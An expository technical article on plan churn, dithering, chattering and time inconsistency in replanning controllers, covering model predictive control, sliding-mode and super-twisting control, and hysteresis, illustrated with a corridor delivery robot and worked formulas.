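# Plan churn, dithering and time inconsistency under repeated replanning

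## What it means for a plan to keep changing

Replanning means making a plan, carrying out part of it, and then planning again from the resulting situation. Robots, chemical plants, delivery fleets and people all work this way. Replanning lets an agent correct its errors, but it also allows failures that a fixed plan cannot have. An agent that reopens its plan at every step may swing between two goals, undo half-finished work, or keep putting off what it meant to do. Engineers, economists and philosophers have each encountered some version of this problem and given it names such as churn, chattering, dithering and time inconsistency. These names refer to different faults, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

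### The receding-horizon loop

Control engineering has the most exact version of replanning. Engineers call it receding-horizon control, or model predictive control (MPC). It emerged in the chemical industry in the 1970s, where, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) recount in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, processes moved slowly enough for the computers of the time to solve an optimization problem between one adjustment and the next. Robots now run the same loop tens or hundreds of times a second. It goes like this:

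1. Measure the current state $x_t$ (for a robot, say, its position and speed).
2. Using a model of how the state responds to inputs, find the sequence of $N$ inputs $u_{t|t}, u_{t+1|t}, \ldots, u_{t+N-1|t}$ with the lowest predicted cost. The symbol $u_{t+k|t}$ stands for the input at time $t+k$ as planned at time $t$.
3. Apply the first input, $u_{t|t}$, and throw the rest away.
4. Move on to time $t+1$ and start again from the measurement.

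The cost in step 2 has the form

$$J_t = h(x_{t+N|t}) + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} g(x_{t+k|t},\, u_{t+k|t}),$$

where $g$ charges for each step inside the window and $h$ stands in for everything that comes after it. Some versions carry out a longer stretch before solving again. The scheme in *Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2026), which deals with systems that mix smooth motion and sudden jumps, follows each plan until a set time has passed or a set number of jumps has occurred, whichever comes first.

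The loop computes $N$ inputs and uses only one so that each plan can start from a fresh measurement. This makes the applied input a function of the robot's current state, which is what feedback means. A plan computed only once depends on where the system started, so it stays the same even if a gust of wind pushes the robot sideways. The ideal alternative is a policy, a rule that gives the best input for every possible state over an unlimited future, but for most systems nobody can compute one, so the loop serves as a substitute. *Receding horizon control with sensor-induced positive semidefinite state penalization* (2026) describes this as stringing together the controls from many finite problems to approximate the feedback effect of the infinite one. The quality of the approximation depends on the window and on $h$. Gammelli and colleagues report that a well-tuned controller often performs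 almost as well as the infinite-horizon ideal, but they also describe a car that brakes too late for an obstacle because its window is short.

Replanning helps because it makes the input depend on the latest measurement, but the input then also depends on the errors in that measurement and on any quirk of the optimizer.

### Two destinations and five reasons to turn round

For example, a delivery robot carries one parcel along a straight corridor 20 metres long and can deliver it to destination A at the left end or destination B at the right. It moves one metre per second and replans every second. If $x$ is its position in metres to the right of the midpoint, A is $10 + x$ metres away and B is $10 - x$, a difference of $2x$. The distances are equal at the midpoint, and each metre the robot moves from there towards one end widens the gap by two metres, so its own progress ought to settle the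 choice of destination quickly.

In the ideal case, the robot would never turn round. Dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, rests on the principle of optimality: the tail of an optimal sequence of decisions is itself optimal for the problem that remains. So if the model is right, nothing disturbs the robot, the objective and end point stay the same, and the best plan is unique, then replanning returns the old plan without its first step. A changed plan therefore has five possible causes: the failure of any of these four conditions, or somebody outside the loop having a say in which plan goes ahead.

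The first is new information. Suppose the robot has walked two metres towards B when a fire door shuts in front of it, and the way round is 30 metres. A is now 12 metres away, so the robot should turn back, even though it has already walked two metres towards B. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025), a catalogue of robot misbehaviour in small grid worlds, likewise counts reversals as adaptive when they respond to a major hazard or a dramatically better route. It also describes a drive in the Czech Republic on which the satnav kept selecting a closed motorway and sending the car round the same loop. The satnav was revising its plan too little, though to an observer the loops would look like indecision.

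Now leave the corridor alone and blur the position sensor. Let the robot stand at $x = 0.3$, with readings that may be off by half a metre either way. Any reading that errs by more than 0.3 metres to the left makes A look nearer, and the next reading may put B back in front. An error smaller than $|x|$ can never do this. For fleets of vehicles that share out targets among themselves, *Global Sensitivity Analysis for the Linear Assignment Problem* (2020) derives intervals of the same kind, within which errors leave the assignment optimal and nobody needs to solve the problem again. Outside them, reassignment in mid-journey can turn into repeated switching. Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues (2009), whose *Real-Time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments* concerns uncrewed aircraft with sensors that may misidentify their targets, describe assignments that constantly flip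 and in the extreme case never converge. Replanning at once is beneficial, they point out, when the planner knows the parameters exactly. With noisy observations it "simply tracks the sensor noise". The stakes in the corridor show how poor the bargain is. At $x = 0.3$ the right choice saves 0.6 metres over the wrong one, while a single false step and the step back cost two. (Hysteresis, a rule that makes the robot keep its current destination unless the other looks better by more than the noise can explain, stops these flips.)

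A plan may also change because the objective has. Howard describes a robot whose risk aversion rises sharply after a nearby threat and then fades, so it switches between a short, risky route and a long, safe one even though the map stays the same. Some changes in the objective are justified. If the dispatcher calls to say that someone at A needs the parcel urgently, the robot's job has changed and it should turn. But if one weight in the objective rises when a motor is warm and falls again when it cools, the resulting turns benefit no one. A moving window can also change the objective unintentionally, because each replanning adds a new step at the far end of the sum in $J_t$.

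Some planners also return different plans for the same inputs. At exactly $x = 0$, the choice may depend on the order in which A*, a standard path-search algorithm (unrelated to destination A), stores two equal candidates, or on a rounding error in the last digit. Howard lists both causes. An easy test is to freeze the inputs and run the planner twice. If the plans differ, changing sensor readings are not the cause. Switching between equally good plans in this way is churn. However, a planner that searches by random sampling can find a better route on the second run, and taking that route is fine.

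Finally, the judge may change. Suppose a supervisor must approve the robot's destination, and the day supervisor prefers B while the night supervisor prefers A. Neither ever changes their mind, but a robot with a long enough job will reverse at every change of shift. Howard describes a version with both judges inside one machine, where a short-sighted local planner and a cautious global one recommend different first steps, and the robot oscillates because it always follows the most recent recommendation. A change of judge is not in itself new information. If the night supervisor knows something about B, that knowledge is a reason to turn, and if she has the authority to set a different aim, the robot should turn once and keep to the new destination. Reversals that depend only on who is on duty are churn, even though each supervisor would call each of their own reversals an improvement.

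### Four words that are easy to confuse

The supervisors show what a definition of churn has to settle. *Plan churn* is change between successive plans that improvement in the plans does not justify, and "improvement" needs a yardstick. Take the incumbent plan, meaning the one that the agent is now carrying out, and strike off the steps already done. Price what remains of it, and price the new plan, both from the present state, on the best present information, and with one and the same objective. The change is warranted if

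$$J(\text{rest of the incumbent}) - J(\text{new plan}) > K,$$

where $K$ is what the change itself costs. The two supervisors have no common $J$, and until someone supplies one the question of who is right has no answer.

Howard's working test for a robot is similar. It detects churn when, over a recent period, the robot replans often, a large share of the early steps are rewritten, and the old and new costs differ by less than some threshold $\delta$. But the costs are the planner's own estimates, so if noise moves them by more than $\delta$, churn will look like a run of improvements.

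Churn doesn't always show in the robot's movements. If B has four loading doors side by side, the robot can walk steadily towards B while its plan switches to a different door every second.

*Dithering* is switching back and forth between goals or actions so that none gets finished. For example, a robot might step towards A, then B, then A again, until its battery runs out. The switching can also be slow, as when a company reverses its strategy every two years. Howard uses the word for indecision between nearly equal routes, regardless of the outcome. Outside the study of planning, "dither" has other meanings. In engineering, it is noise or vibration added deliberately, for instance to a sound signal before rounding it to digital values, so that the rounding errors do not form audible patterns. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, "dithering" can mean exploring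 by occasionally taking a random action.

*Chattering* is very fast switching of a control signal around a decision boundary. Here the robot must instead hold still at the midpoint, using a motor that has only two settings, full left and full right. Whenever it is right of the midpoint it drives left, overshoots, and drives right again. The motor reverses many times a second and the gears wear out, but the robot stays close to the midpoint. This is not dithering, because the robot still does its job. The rule for holding still also pushes the robot back toward the midpoint from both sides, whereas a rule of going to the nearer destination pushes it away.

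*Time inconsistency* means that a planner rejects its own earlier plan although nothing unforeseen has happened. Suppose the robot has its parcel again and uses one unit of energy per metre. After a delivery to A it must wait four seconds and then climb a ramp, which uses 8 units; after a delivery to B it can just park. The planner's model includes all this, but its window covers only 12 seconds. From $x = -1$ the robot would reach A in 9 seconds and the ramp in 13, just outside the window. The planner therefore counts 9 units for A and 11 for B, and the robot sets off for A. One second later, at $x = -2$, the ramp is 12 seconds away and inside the window. A now needs $8 + 8 = 16$ units against 12 for B, so the robot turns round. That takes it back to $x = -1$, where the ramp is outside the window and the planner prefers A again.

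The robot will go on like this until its battery is empty, even though there is no noise or new information and the way plans are judged stays the same. A window of 13 seconds would have sent it to B at the start, for 11 units against 17. The first turn is already time inconsistency, and the repetition makes it dithering as well. Both terms can apply because dithering describes a pattern of behaviour, while time inconsistency concerns the reason for it.

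### Counting the changes

Three simple measures of plan change are in use or easy to take. The first is the number of switches per unit of time. The second is the number of reversals, meaning returns to a plan the agent had already dropped (Howard looks for them as an ABAB pattern in the first step). The third is discarded work, meaning effort that does not contribute to the finished job. For the robot, this is the distance it walks beyond the direct ten metres from the midpoint.

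Here are three deliveries to B, all starting at $x = 0$, with one plan a second:

| Successive plans | Switches per minute | Reversals | Extra metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, then B to the end | 13 (3 in 14 seconds) | 2 | 4 |
| A eight times, then B to the end | 2 (1 in 26 seconds) | 0 | 16 |
| B by door 1, door 2, door 3, then door 4 to the end | 18 (3 in 10 seconds) | 0 | 0 |

Each measure ranks a different delivery as the worst. The delivery with the four doors has the highest rate of switching, though the switches did not set the robot back. The one with the early flicker has the most reversals, and the one with the long walk towards A has the most discarded work. That last delivery may be the only one of the three in which the robot did nothing wrong. If A had a locked door that the robot could see only from two metres away, turning round was warranted, and the robot lost the 16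 metres only because it found out late.

The first two measures also depend on how much detail one includes when describing a plan. If a plan is just the name of a destination, the delivery with the four doors contains no switch. A graded measure such as edit distance, which counts how many steps differ between two plans, reduces this problem, but someone still has to decide what counts as a step.

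A zero in the last column also doesn't mean that the changes did no harm, because somebody may be waiting at door 1. Bertuccelli and colleagues similarly argue that continuous reassignment may lead people who supervise fleets of aircraft to make more errors, and that it is hardest to justify when sensor noise is the main cause.

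## Chattering in relay and sliding-mode control

A robot that must stay at the midpoint of a corridor, using a motor with only two settings, is about the simplest case of chattering. Engineers call its controller a relay, after the electrical switch. If $x$ is the robot's position and $U$ its speed, its velocity is $-U\,\mathrm{sign}(x)$, where $\mathrm{sign}(x)$ is 1 to the right of the midpoint and $-1$ to the left. In theory the robot reaches the midpoint and stays there, but a real robot keeps crossing it because its motor always reacts a little late.

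### A relay that reacts late

Suppose each reading takes $\tau$ seconds to reach the motor. The motion then obeys

$$x'(t) = -U\,\mathrm{sign}\big(x(t-\tau)\big).$$

When the robot crosses the midpoint going left, its delayed readings still show it on the right for another $\tau$ seconds, so it keeps going left until $x = -U\tau$. It then takes $\tau$ seconds to get back to the midpoint and overshoots for $\tau$ seconds on the other side. A full cycle contains four such stretches, so the swing has amplitude $U\tau$ and period $4\tau$. Sampling has much the same effect as delay, since a controller that reads its sensor once a millisecond can detect a crossing up to a millisecond late.

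One remedy is a relay with hysteresis, which reverses the motor only when the reading lies more than $h$ beyond the midpoint. The robot now travels the extra distance $h$ before the delay even begins to count, so the amplitude becomes $h + U\tau$ and the period $4(h/U + \tau)$. At a speed of one metre per second this gives:

| Delay $\tau$ | Band $h$ | Amplitude | Period | Reversals per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
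| 0.05 s | 0 | 5 cm | 0.2 s | 10 |
| 0.05 s | 5 cm | 10 cm | 0.4 s | 5 |
| 0.05 s | 15 cm | 20 cm | 0.8 s | 2.5 |
| 0.005 s | 0 | 0.5 cm | 0.02 s | 100 |

In every row the amplitude times the number of reversals per second is 50 cm/s, or $U/2$. The band makes the motor reverse less often, but the error grows in proportion. A quicker sensor reduces the error but makes the motor reverse more often. In all four cases the robot also travels a metre every second while staying in roughly the same place, and only a lower $U$ reduces that distance.

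*Twenty Hopf-like bifurcations in piecewise-smooth dynamical systems* (2019) treats hysteresis and delay as two ways to turn a stable resting point on a switching boundary into a limit cycle, a closed path that nearby motions settle into. According to *Self-sustained oscillations in discrete-time relay feedback systems* (2025), a sampled relay system with a delay often permits oscillations of several different periods. In the corridor, for instance, a swing of period $4\tau/5$ also satisfies the equation if the readings in transit at the start already contain the right pattern of reversals.

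### Sliding along a surface

A heavier robot has momentum, so its motor sets the acceleration and not the speed. A relay that looked only at position would send it back and forth indefinitely. Sliding-mode control, which Soviet engineers developed in the 1950s and 1960s, instead switches on a combination of position and velocity such as

$$\sigma = x' + \lambda x.$$

Wherever $\sigma = 0$ we have $x' = -\lambda x$, so the distance from the midpoint shrinks exponentially. The states with $\sigma = 0$ form the sliding surface, which here is a line in the plane of position and velocity. The designer picks a surface on which the system behaves well, and the relay then only has to bring the state to it and hold it there.

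To reach zero and stay there, $\sigma$ must always move towards it, which gives the reaching condition $\sigma\sigma' < 0$. Take the scalar case $\sigma' = f + u$ with the relay $u = -\rho\,\mathrm{sign}(\sigma)$, where $f$ is an unknown disturbance with $|f| \le L$. If $\rho > L$, then $|\sigma|$ falls at a rate of at least $\rho - L$ and reaches zero within $|\sigma(0)|/(\rho - L)$ seconds. The designer needs to know only the bound on $f$, which is much of the method's appeal. From then on, the ideal relay switches infinitely fast, and its average output cancels $f$ exactly.

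Pérez-Ventura (2025), in *The Bode Plots for Sliding-Mode Control Design*, simulated this case with $\rho = 5$, $L = 1$ and $\sigma(0) = 1$. As expected for these values, $\sigma$ reached zero within a quarter of a second. With time steps of 0.0001 seconds, it then stayed within 0.0006 of zero, which is as far as it can travel in one step at its top speed of $5 + 1$. He then added an actuator that the design had left out, which follows its commands with a time constant $\mu$ of 0.05 seconds, and kept the controller unchanged. With a constant disturbance of 1, the actuator made $\sigma$ oscillate with a period of 0.327 seconds and an amplitude of 0.163, more than 250 times as large as before.

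A method called harmonic balance predicts these figures well. It treats the swing as a sine wave and looks for the amplitude $A$ and frequency $\omega$ that come back unchanged after one trip round the loop. A relay of gain $M$ turns a sine wave of amplitude $A$ into a square wave whose main component is $4M/(\pi A)$ times as large. The actuator and the plant together bring that component back with the right timing only at $\omega = 1/\mu$, where they scale it by $\mu/2$. Setting the product of the two factors to 1 gives

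$$A = \frac{2M\mu}{\pi}, \qquad \omega = \frac{1}{\mu}.$$

These formulas appear in *Is It Reasonable to Substitute Discontinuous SMC by Continuous HOSMC?* (Pérez Ventura and Fridman, 2017). They leave out the disturbance, and for $M = 5$ and $\mu = 0.05$ they give an amplitude of 0.159 and a period of 0.314 seconds. The time constant plays the same role as the delay in the corridor. Predictive safety filters, which override a controller just before it would break a constraint, can also chatter at the edge of the safe region.

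### Infinitely many switches in finite time

Infinitely fast switching is a strange thing to ask of a machine, and some controllers approach it in stages. *Twisting* is one of them. *Introduction to High-Order Sliding Modes* gives the example $u = -5\,\mathrm{sign}(x) - 3\,\mathrm{sign}(x')$, where $u$ sets the acceleration. Let the robot leave the midpoint to the right at speed $v$ with no disturbance. It brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after $v/8$ seconds, at a distance of $v^2/16$. On the way back the two terms oppose each other, so it accelerates at only 2 m/s² and crosses the midpoint $v/4$ seconds later at speed $v/2$. The same thing then happens on the left at half the speed and in half the time. The total time is

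$$\frac{3v}{8}\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac14 + \cdots\right) = \frac{3v}{4}.$$

A robot that starts at 1 m/s comes to rest after 0.75 seconds, and in that time the controller switches infinitely often. Mathematicians call this Zeno behaviour, after Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. A simulation that jumps from one switch to the next never gets past 0.75 seconds. A real controller can't complete the sequence either. If it samples once a millisecond, the tenth swing to one side would be over before the next sample, and from then on the robot shows ordinary chattering.

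### What the switching does to a machine

Engineers mostly object to chattering because of wear and heat. *A new approach of a path-tracking system of a differential drive robot* (2026) notes that a motor's inertia smooths out much of the vibration, but warns that raw switching still causes wear and inductive heating in the driver circuits. The paper offers this warning as a reason for a design choice, not as a measurement. *Benchmarking Controllers for Low-Cost Agricultural SCARA Manipulators* (2025) likewise warns of damage to a low-cost robot arm's hardware. Its simulated drive holds the voltage at zero for 10 milliseconds whenever it changes sign, to protect the circuit that reverses the motor. The pause also delays each reversal, so the joint will overshoot further if it coasts in the meantime.

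Levant (2010), in *Chattering Analysis*, proposed a way to tell harmful chattering from harmless. He imagines the moving part rubbing against a surface and adds up the heat released by motion absent from the ideal trajectory. He then lets the imperfections (delay, noise, actuator lag) shrink to nothing. If the heat also vanishes, the chattering is *infinitesimal*; if it settles at a finite amount, the chattering is *bounded*; and if it grows without limit, the chattering is *unbounded*. Levant regards only infinitesimal chattering as harmless. Amplitude alone can mislead. With a delay of a millionth of a second, the corridor robot's swing is invisible, but the robot still covers a metre of track every second, so its chattering is bounded. Levant proves that chattering in the standard sliding mode is bounded in general.

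Chattering can also occur without a relay. Levant describes an aircraft whose horizontal stabilizer, a control surface on the tail, stopped responding for 1/32 of a second whenever its command changed sign. In simulations from 1994, a linear controller made the stabilizer chatter because the gain was high. A higher-order sliding-mode controller replaced the linear one and went into the operational system in 1997.

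### Smoothing, filtering and lowering the gain

The oldest fix replaces the sign function near the surface with a straight line. Within a boundary layer of width $\Phi$ on either side, the controller applies $-U\sigma/\Phi$, and outside it the controller applies full power as before. For the corridor robot this means $x' = -(U/\Phi)\,x(t-\tau)$ near the midpoint, and the swings die out only if $U\tau/\Phi < \pi/2$. With the delay of 0.05 seconds, $\Phi$ must be at least 3.2 cm. The layer makes the controller less accurate. If the floor slopes so that the robot drifts at 0.3 m/s and $\Phi$ is 10 cm, the robot comes to rest 3 cm from the midpoint, where the motor exactly cancels the drift.

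Boiko (2011), in *Analysis of Chattering in Sliding Mode Control Systems*, reached the same conclusion for actuators that the design leaves out. The boundary layer stops the chattering only if the line across it is shallow enough. In his example the critical slope is 99.99. Above it, the system oscillates at about 100 radians per second, close to the natural frequency of the neglected actuator. Making the line five times steeper barely changes that frequency. Sensor noise causes a similar problem. In Levant's pendulum simulation, a controller with a steep boundary layer performed practically the same as a plain relay.

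A low-pass filter on the relay's output removes the fast component before it reaches the motor, but the filter sits inside the loop and adds lag, which increases the error. Since $A = 2M\mu/\pi$, a filter that doubled the effective $\mu$ would double the swing and halve its frequency.

Filtering is more useful for measuring the disturbance. In Pérez-Ventura's simulation with the actuator, the relay's output averaged 0.9994 when the disturbance was 1. *Adaptive Super-Twist Control with Minimal Chattering Effect*, by Utkin, Poznyak and Ordaz, uses a low-pass filter to make this measurement and reduces the gain to the minimum that keeps the system on the surface. By the formula above, cutting the relay's gain from 5 to 1.2 would shrink the swing from 0.16 to about 0.04. However, the guaranteed time to reach the surface from $\sigma = 1$ would rise from a quarter of a second to five seconds.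 And if the disturbance jumped from 1 to 2, the state would leave the surface until the filter caught up.

### Super-twisting and the dispute over actuators

Higher-order sliding modes keep the switching but move it to where the motor does not feel it directly. The best known is the super-twisting algorithm, which Levant published in 1993:

$$u = -k_1\,|\sigma|^{1/2}\,\mathrm{sign}(\sigma) + v, \qquad v' = -k_2\,\mathrm{sign}(\sigma).$$

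The sign function now sets only the rate at which $v$ rises or falls, so $u$ never jumps. $v$ builds up until it cancels the disturbance, while the square-root term pulls $\sigma$ towards zero. The designer must know a bound $\Delta$ on how fast the disturbance changes, whereas the relay needed a bound on the disturbance's size. Common settings are $k_1 = 1.5\sqrt{\Delta}$ and $k_2 = 1.1\Delta$. A load that arrives all at once, like a parcel dropped onto the robot, violates the bound $\Delta$.

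Boiko, Fridman and Iriarte (2005) showed in *Analysis of Chattering in Continuous Sliding Mode Control* that super-twisting can settle into a steady oscillation once an actuator is present, always at a lower frequency than the relay's. Many engineers had described such schemes as free of chattering because $u$ is continuous, but they called this a misconception. The controller still has infinite gain at zero, because the square root is infinitely steep there. For an actuator with a time constant of 0.01 seconds, they predicted a frequency of 66.2 radians per second, and a simulation gave 65.0.

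Levant's theorems appear to contradict them. He proved that fast actuators and sensors cause only infinitesimal chattering if the switching occurs in the derivative of the control. In *Accuracy of Homogeneous Sliding Modes in the Presence of Fast Actuators*, Levant and Fridman (2010) added that sensitivity to such actuators falls as the order of the sliding mode rises. But Vadim Utkin, a founder of the field, gave examples in which super-twisting chattered with a larger amplitude than an ordinary relay.

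Pérez Ventura's 2017 paper was a reply to Utkin, and its formulas go a long way towards settling the matter. For a disturbance of size at most $\delta$ and rate of change at most $\Delta$, with gains that minimise the super-twisting swing, the amplitudes are

$$A_{\text{relay}} \approx 0.70\,\delta\mu, \qquad A_{\text{super-twisting}} \approx 5.6\,\Delta\mu^2.$$

They are equal at $\mu^* = 0.125\,\delta/\Delta$. With a slower actuator the relay has the smaller swing, and with a faster one super-twisting does. Simulations of Utkin's own example, where $\delta = \Delta = 60$, bear this out. "Power" here is half the square of amplitude times frequency, which comes to the mean squared speed of the swing:

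| Actuator time constant | Relay amplitude | Super-twisting amplitude | Relay power | Super-twisting power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 8.7 | 13.6 | 927 | 1,152 |
| 0.125 s | 5.4 | 5.3 | 927 | 450 |
| 0.1 s | 4.3 | 3.4 | 927 | 288 |

The relay's power stays the same however fast the actuator is, just as the corridor robot covers a metre a second whatever its delay. Super-twisting's power falls with $\mu^2$, which is the vanishing heat in Levant's theorem. So Boiko and Fridman were right that the oscillation exists, and Levant was right that it fades as the actuator gets faster. The actuators in Utkin's examples are too slow for that limit to be much use. Levant notes that whether an actuator counts as fast depends on the controller and the plant.

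These are calculations and simulations, but researchers have since tested the methods on hardware. Ortega, Fang and Romero (2025), in *Some Reflections on Sliding Mode Designs in Control Systems*, wrote that chattering seems intrinsic to sliding-mode control. Defenders answered that better tuning would fix it. Cervantes-Pérez, Santibáñez and colleagues (2026), in *A Response to the Reply Presented in "A Fair Comparison"*, tried the defenders' tuning rules on a real pendulum with a 22-kilogram link and a 1-millisecond sampling period. They used super-twisting as an *observer*, a program that estimates the pendulum's velocity from its measured position. With good prior values for the friction, the estimates followed the true velocity fairly well but chattered visibly, and they chattered more when the assumed bound on the disturbance was raised from 20 to 80. A rival observer without a sliding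 mode gave a smooth estimate. The tuning rules also require that bound in advance, but in this system the bound determines the gains, the gains affect the estimate, and the disturbance depends partly on the estimate.

Ortega and Romero helped design the rival observer and co-wrote the 2026 report, so this is not a neutral test. It also measured ripple in a computed velocity while the motor followed a preset torque, so it gives no figure for wear or heat. The ripple could reach the motor once a controller used the estimate. The tracking controller that Cervantes-Pérez and colleagues describe offsets friction by adding a torque with the same sign as the estimated velocity. Near standstill, a ripple of a hundredth of a radian per second either side of zero would flip that sign. With the pendulum's measured friction of about 11.6 newton-metres, each flip would change the torque by about 23 newton-metres.

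## Hysteresis and the choice between goals under noise

Hysteresis made the relay less accurate at holding the robot at the midpoint of the corridor. But a robot with a parcel must leave the midpoint and reach either A or B, and it may need a little hysteresis to get there. Without hysteresis, arbitrarily small measurement errors can in principle keep the robot near the midpoint forever.

### A theorem about rules without memory

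Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues stated the general result in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance* (2006). It applies to any rule that chooses its command from the current measurement alone and, without noise, always brings the robot to A or B and keeps it there. The starting points that lead to A must then somewhere border those that lead to B. For the rule of going to the nearer end, this border is the midpoint. If the robot starts within any distance $\varepsilon$ of the border, however small, some sequence of measurement errors no larger than $\varepsilon$ can keep it within $\varepsilon$ of the border forever. A cleverer formula doesn't help, because the theorem also covers rules whose commands jump suddenly.

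Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues, in *Hybrid MPC*, proved a version for controllers that act in steps, and their argument is short. Suppose the robot moves less than $\delta$ metres between one reading and the next. It stands at $x$, on B's side of the border but less than $\delta$ from it. Choose a point $z$ on A's side that is less than $\delta$ from $x$, and let the sensor report $z$. The robot then makes the move that suits $z$; call it $s$. A robot really at $z$ would land at $z + s$, still on A's side, because a noise-free robot bound for A stays among the points that lead to A. The real robot lands at $x + s$, and there are two cases:

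- If $x + s$ is on A's side, the robot has crossed the border during a move shorter than $\delta$, so it is less than $\delta$ from the border.
- If $x + s$ is on B's side, the border runs between $x + s$ and $z + s$. These points are as far apart as $x$ and $z$, so again the robot is less than $\delta$ from the border.

The same trick then works at every later reading. A robot that walks at one metre per second and replans ten times a second covers 10 cm between readings, so errors of about 10 cm are enough to trap it. If it replans a thousand times a second, errors of about a millimetre are enough. Replanning more often usually protects an agent from stale information, but here it makes the agent easier to trap.

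The problem comes from choosing between goals, not from feedback itself. For comparison, Tuna and colleagues consider a robot with a single target, which ends up within a distance of the target proportional to the noise, however often it takes readings.

An obstacle brings back the difficulty even with one target, because the robot has to pass it on the left or the right. Bad readings can hold the robot on the border between the points from which it goes left and those from which it goes right, until it hits the obstacle. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, 2022) found this weakness in policies trained with two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, where a small amount of measurement noise near such a border could make the robot crash.

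The theorem also covers standard MPC, because the controller's next input depends only on the latest measurement. Tuna and colleagues acknowledge that MPC without hard constraints tolerates some noise, but in tasks with a choice of this kind, that tolerance shrinks as the time between measurements gets shorter. *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grimm, Messina and colleagues, 2003) gives cases where the controller has no tolerance at all because of constraints on the state, or constraints on the end of the plan combined with a short planning window. According to Rawlings (2025), the study of how much disturbance MPC can withstand by itself began with similar examples from 2004.

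### Random noise is weaker

The theorem assumes that the errors are chosen by an opponent who knows where the robot is and always misleads it in the most harmful direction. Few sensors behave like that. A related objection applies even without noise. Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2019) explain in *A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space* that a smooth navigation rule can get past an obstacle to its target from every starting point except a set of measure zero. A robot placed at random has probability zero of starting in that set.

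Suppose the errors in the corridor are independent from one reading to the next and spread evenly over half a metre either way. At a distance of $d$ metres from the midpoint, with $d < 0.5$, the robot picks the nearer end with probability $\tfrac12 + d$, so on average it moves outwards at $2d$ metres per second. This average speed increases as the robot moves away from the midpoint, and beyond half a metre no error is large enough to make it pick the farther end.

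With a perfect sensor, the robot would cover that half-metre in 0.5 seconds. If it starts at the midpoint and takes ten noisy readings a second, it needs 0.9 seconds on average and changes its destination about three times. With a thousand readings a second, it needs about two seconds and changes its destination about 900 times. So random noise delays the robot by a second or two. This delay grows only with the logarithm of the replanning rate, while the number of changes grows roughly in proportion to the rate.

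The two-second delay is trivial for a parcel robot, but a vehicle heading for an obstacle may not have that much time. Opponents also occur in practice. Tuna and colleagues simulated a vehicle that had to get past an obstacle that copied its sideways position with a one-step delay. Whenever the vehicle moved right, the obstacle followed, the route around the left became shorter, and the vehicle turned back. Under standard MPC, it never reached its target. They point out that a moving obstacle acts like a large error in the vehicle's measurement of its distance from a fixed one.

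### A mode and a margin

The remedy of Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues is to let the controller remember which target it has chosen. It keeps a mode $q$, here 1 or 2, and a score $V_q(x)$ for each target. The score is zero at its own target and positive elsewhere, and it falls as long as the robot heads for that target. (Control engineers call such a score a Lyapunov function.) The designer picks two constants, $\mu > 1$ and $\lambda > 0$, and the controller follows two rules:

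- It may stay in mode $q$ while $V_q \le \mu \min_p V_p$.
- It may switch from $q$ to another mode $p$ once $V_q \ge (\mu - \lambda) V_p$.

The margin is meaningful only if $\mu - \lambda$ is above 1. The two rules are made to overlap because otherwise a robot at the threshold could get a reading that forbids switching, followed by readings that forbid staying. Sanfelice, Teel and colleagues, in *On the robustness to measurement noise and unmodeled dynamics of stability*, show that the equations then have no solution, however small the noise is. An ordinary program avoids this deadlock because its "if" statement always takes one branch or the other.

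Their worked example has targets at $-1$ and $+1$ on a line through the plane, with $\mu = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.7$, and scores that grow with the square of the distance. Let the robot be in mode 1, heading for $-1$, while it stands on the line at $x > 0$. It may switch once

$$(1+x)^2 \ge 1.3\,(1-x)^2, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad x \ge \frac{\sqrt{1.3}-1}{\sqrt{1.3}+1} \approx 0.066.$$

With 2 in place of 1.3, the same formula gives 0.17, beyond which the robot must switch. In mode 2 the thresholds are $-0.066$ and $-0.17$.

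Sanfelice and colleagues say this controller can tolerate noise of up to about 0.12, roughly the distance between the two points where switching first becomes possible. That figure applies to a robot at one of those points. At the midpoint, an error of 0.07 to the right can put the robot into mode 2 and one of 0.07 to the left can put it back into mode 1, so an opponent needs only about half as much noise to hold it there. A controller that switched only when it had to would be safe up to 0.17.

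In the 20-metre corridor these distances are ten times as long. The robot may change its destination 0.66 metres past the midpoint and must do so at 1.7 metres. A sensor that errs by at most half a metre can therefore make it switch once, but never back. The drawback is that the robot may keep heading for the farther destination. If it is set down 1.6 metres to the right of the midpoint while in the mode for A, it may walk 11.6 metres to A when B was 8.4 metres away. Because the score is a squared distance, $\mu = 2$ permits a walk up to $\sqrt2$ times as long as necessary.

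### Margins inside a predictive controller

A cruder remedy in MPC is to carry out several steps of each plan before measuring again. With enough steps, the robot will be well clear of the border by the next reading, but it will also be slow to detect a fire door. Tuna and colleagues proposed two controllers that still measure at every step.

*MPC with memory* stores the next $M$ inputs of its last plan. At each step it solves the planning problem twice, once freely and once with the plan required to begin with the stored inputs. It adopts the free plan, which has cost $V$, only if the constrained plan's cost $W$ satisfies $W > \mu V$. This rule protects only the first $M$ steps of the last plan, because the controller reoptimizes everything after them. With $M = 5$ and $\mu = 1.4$, the vehicle that the moving obstacle had blocked kept to one side and got past.

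*MPC with logic* gives each goal its own cost function and uses a mode to record the current goal. The controller switches goals only when the current goal's cost, $V_q$, exceeds $\mu$ times the lowest cost among the alternatives. In one example, a motor can swing a pendulum upright either clockwise or anticlockwise, and the controller treats the two directions as separate targets. Sanfelice writes in *Hybrid Model Predictive Control* that the hysteresis in both schemes prevents chattering.

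Tuna and colleagues tested the version with logic on a vehicle that moves forward at constant speed towards a block one unit high and must steer above or below it. They drew the measurement errors at random, evenly between $-0.8$ and $0.8$, and ran each setting 50,000 times. In this problem the two switching lines lie $s = \ln\mu$ apart. The table gives results for a time step of 0.1 and for one of 0.001:

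| Spacing $s$ | Margin $\mu$ | Crashes, step 0.1 | Crashes, step 0.001 | Switches per run, step 0.1 | Switches per run, step 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,110 | 6,125 | 2.6 | 263 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1,575 | 2,638 | 1.1 | 101 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 47 | 298 | 0.46 | 17.7 |
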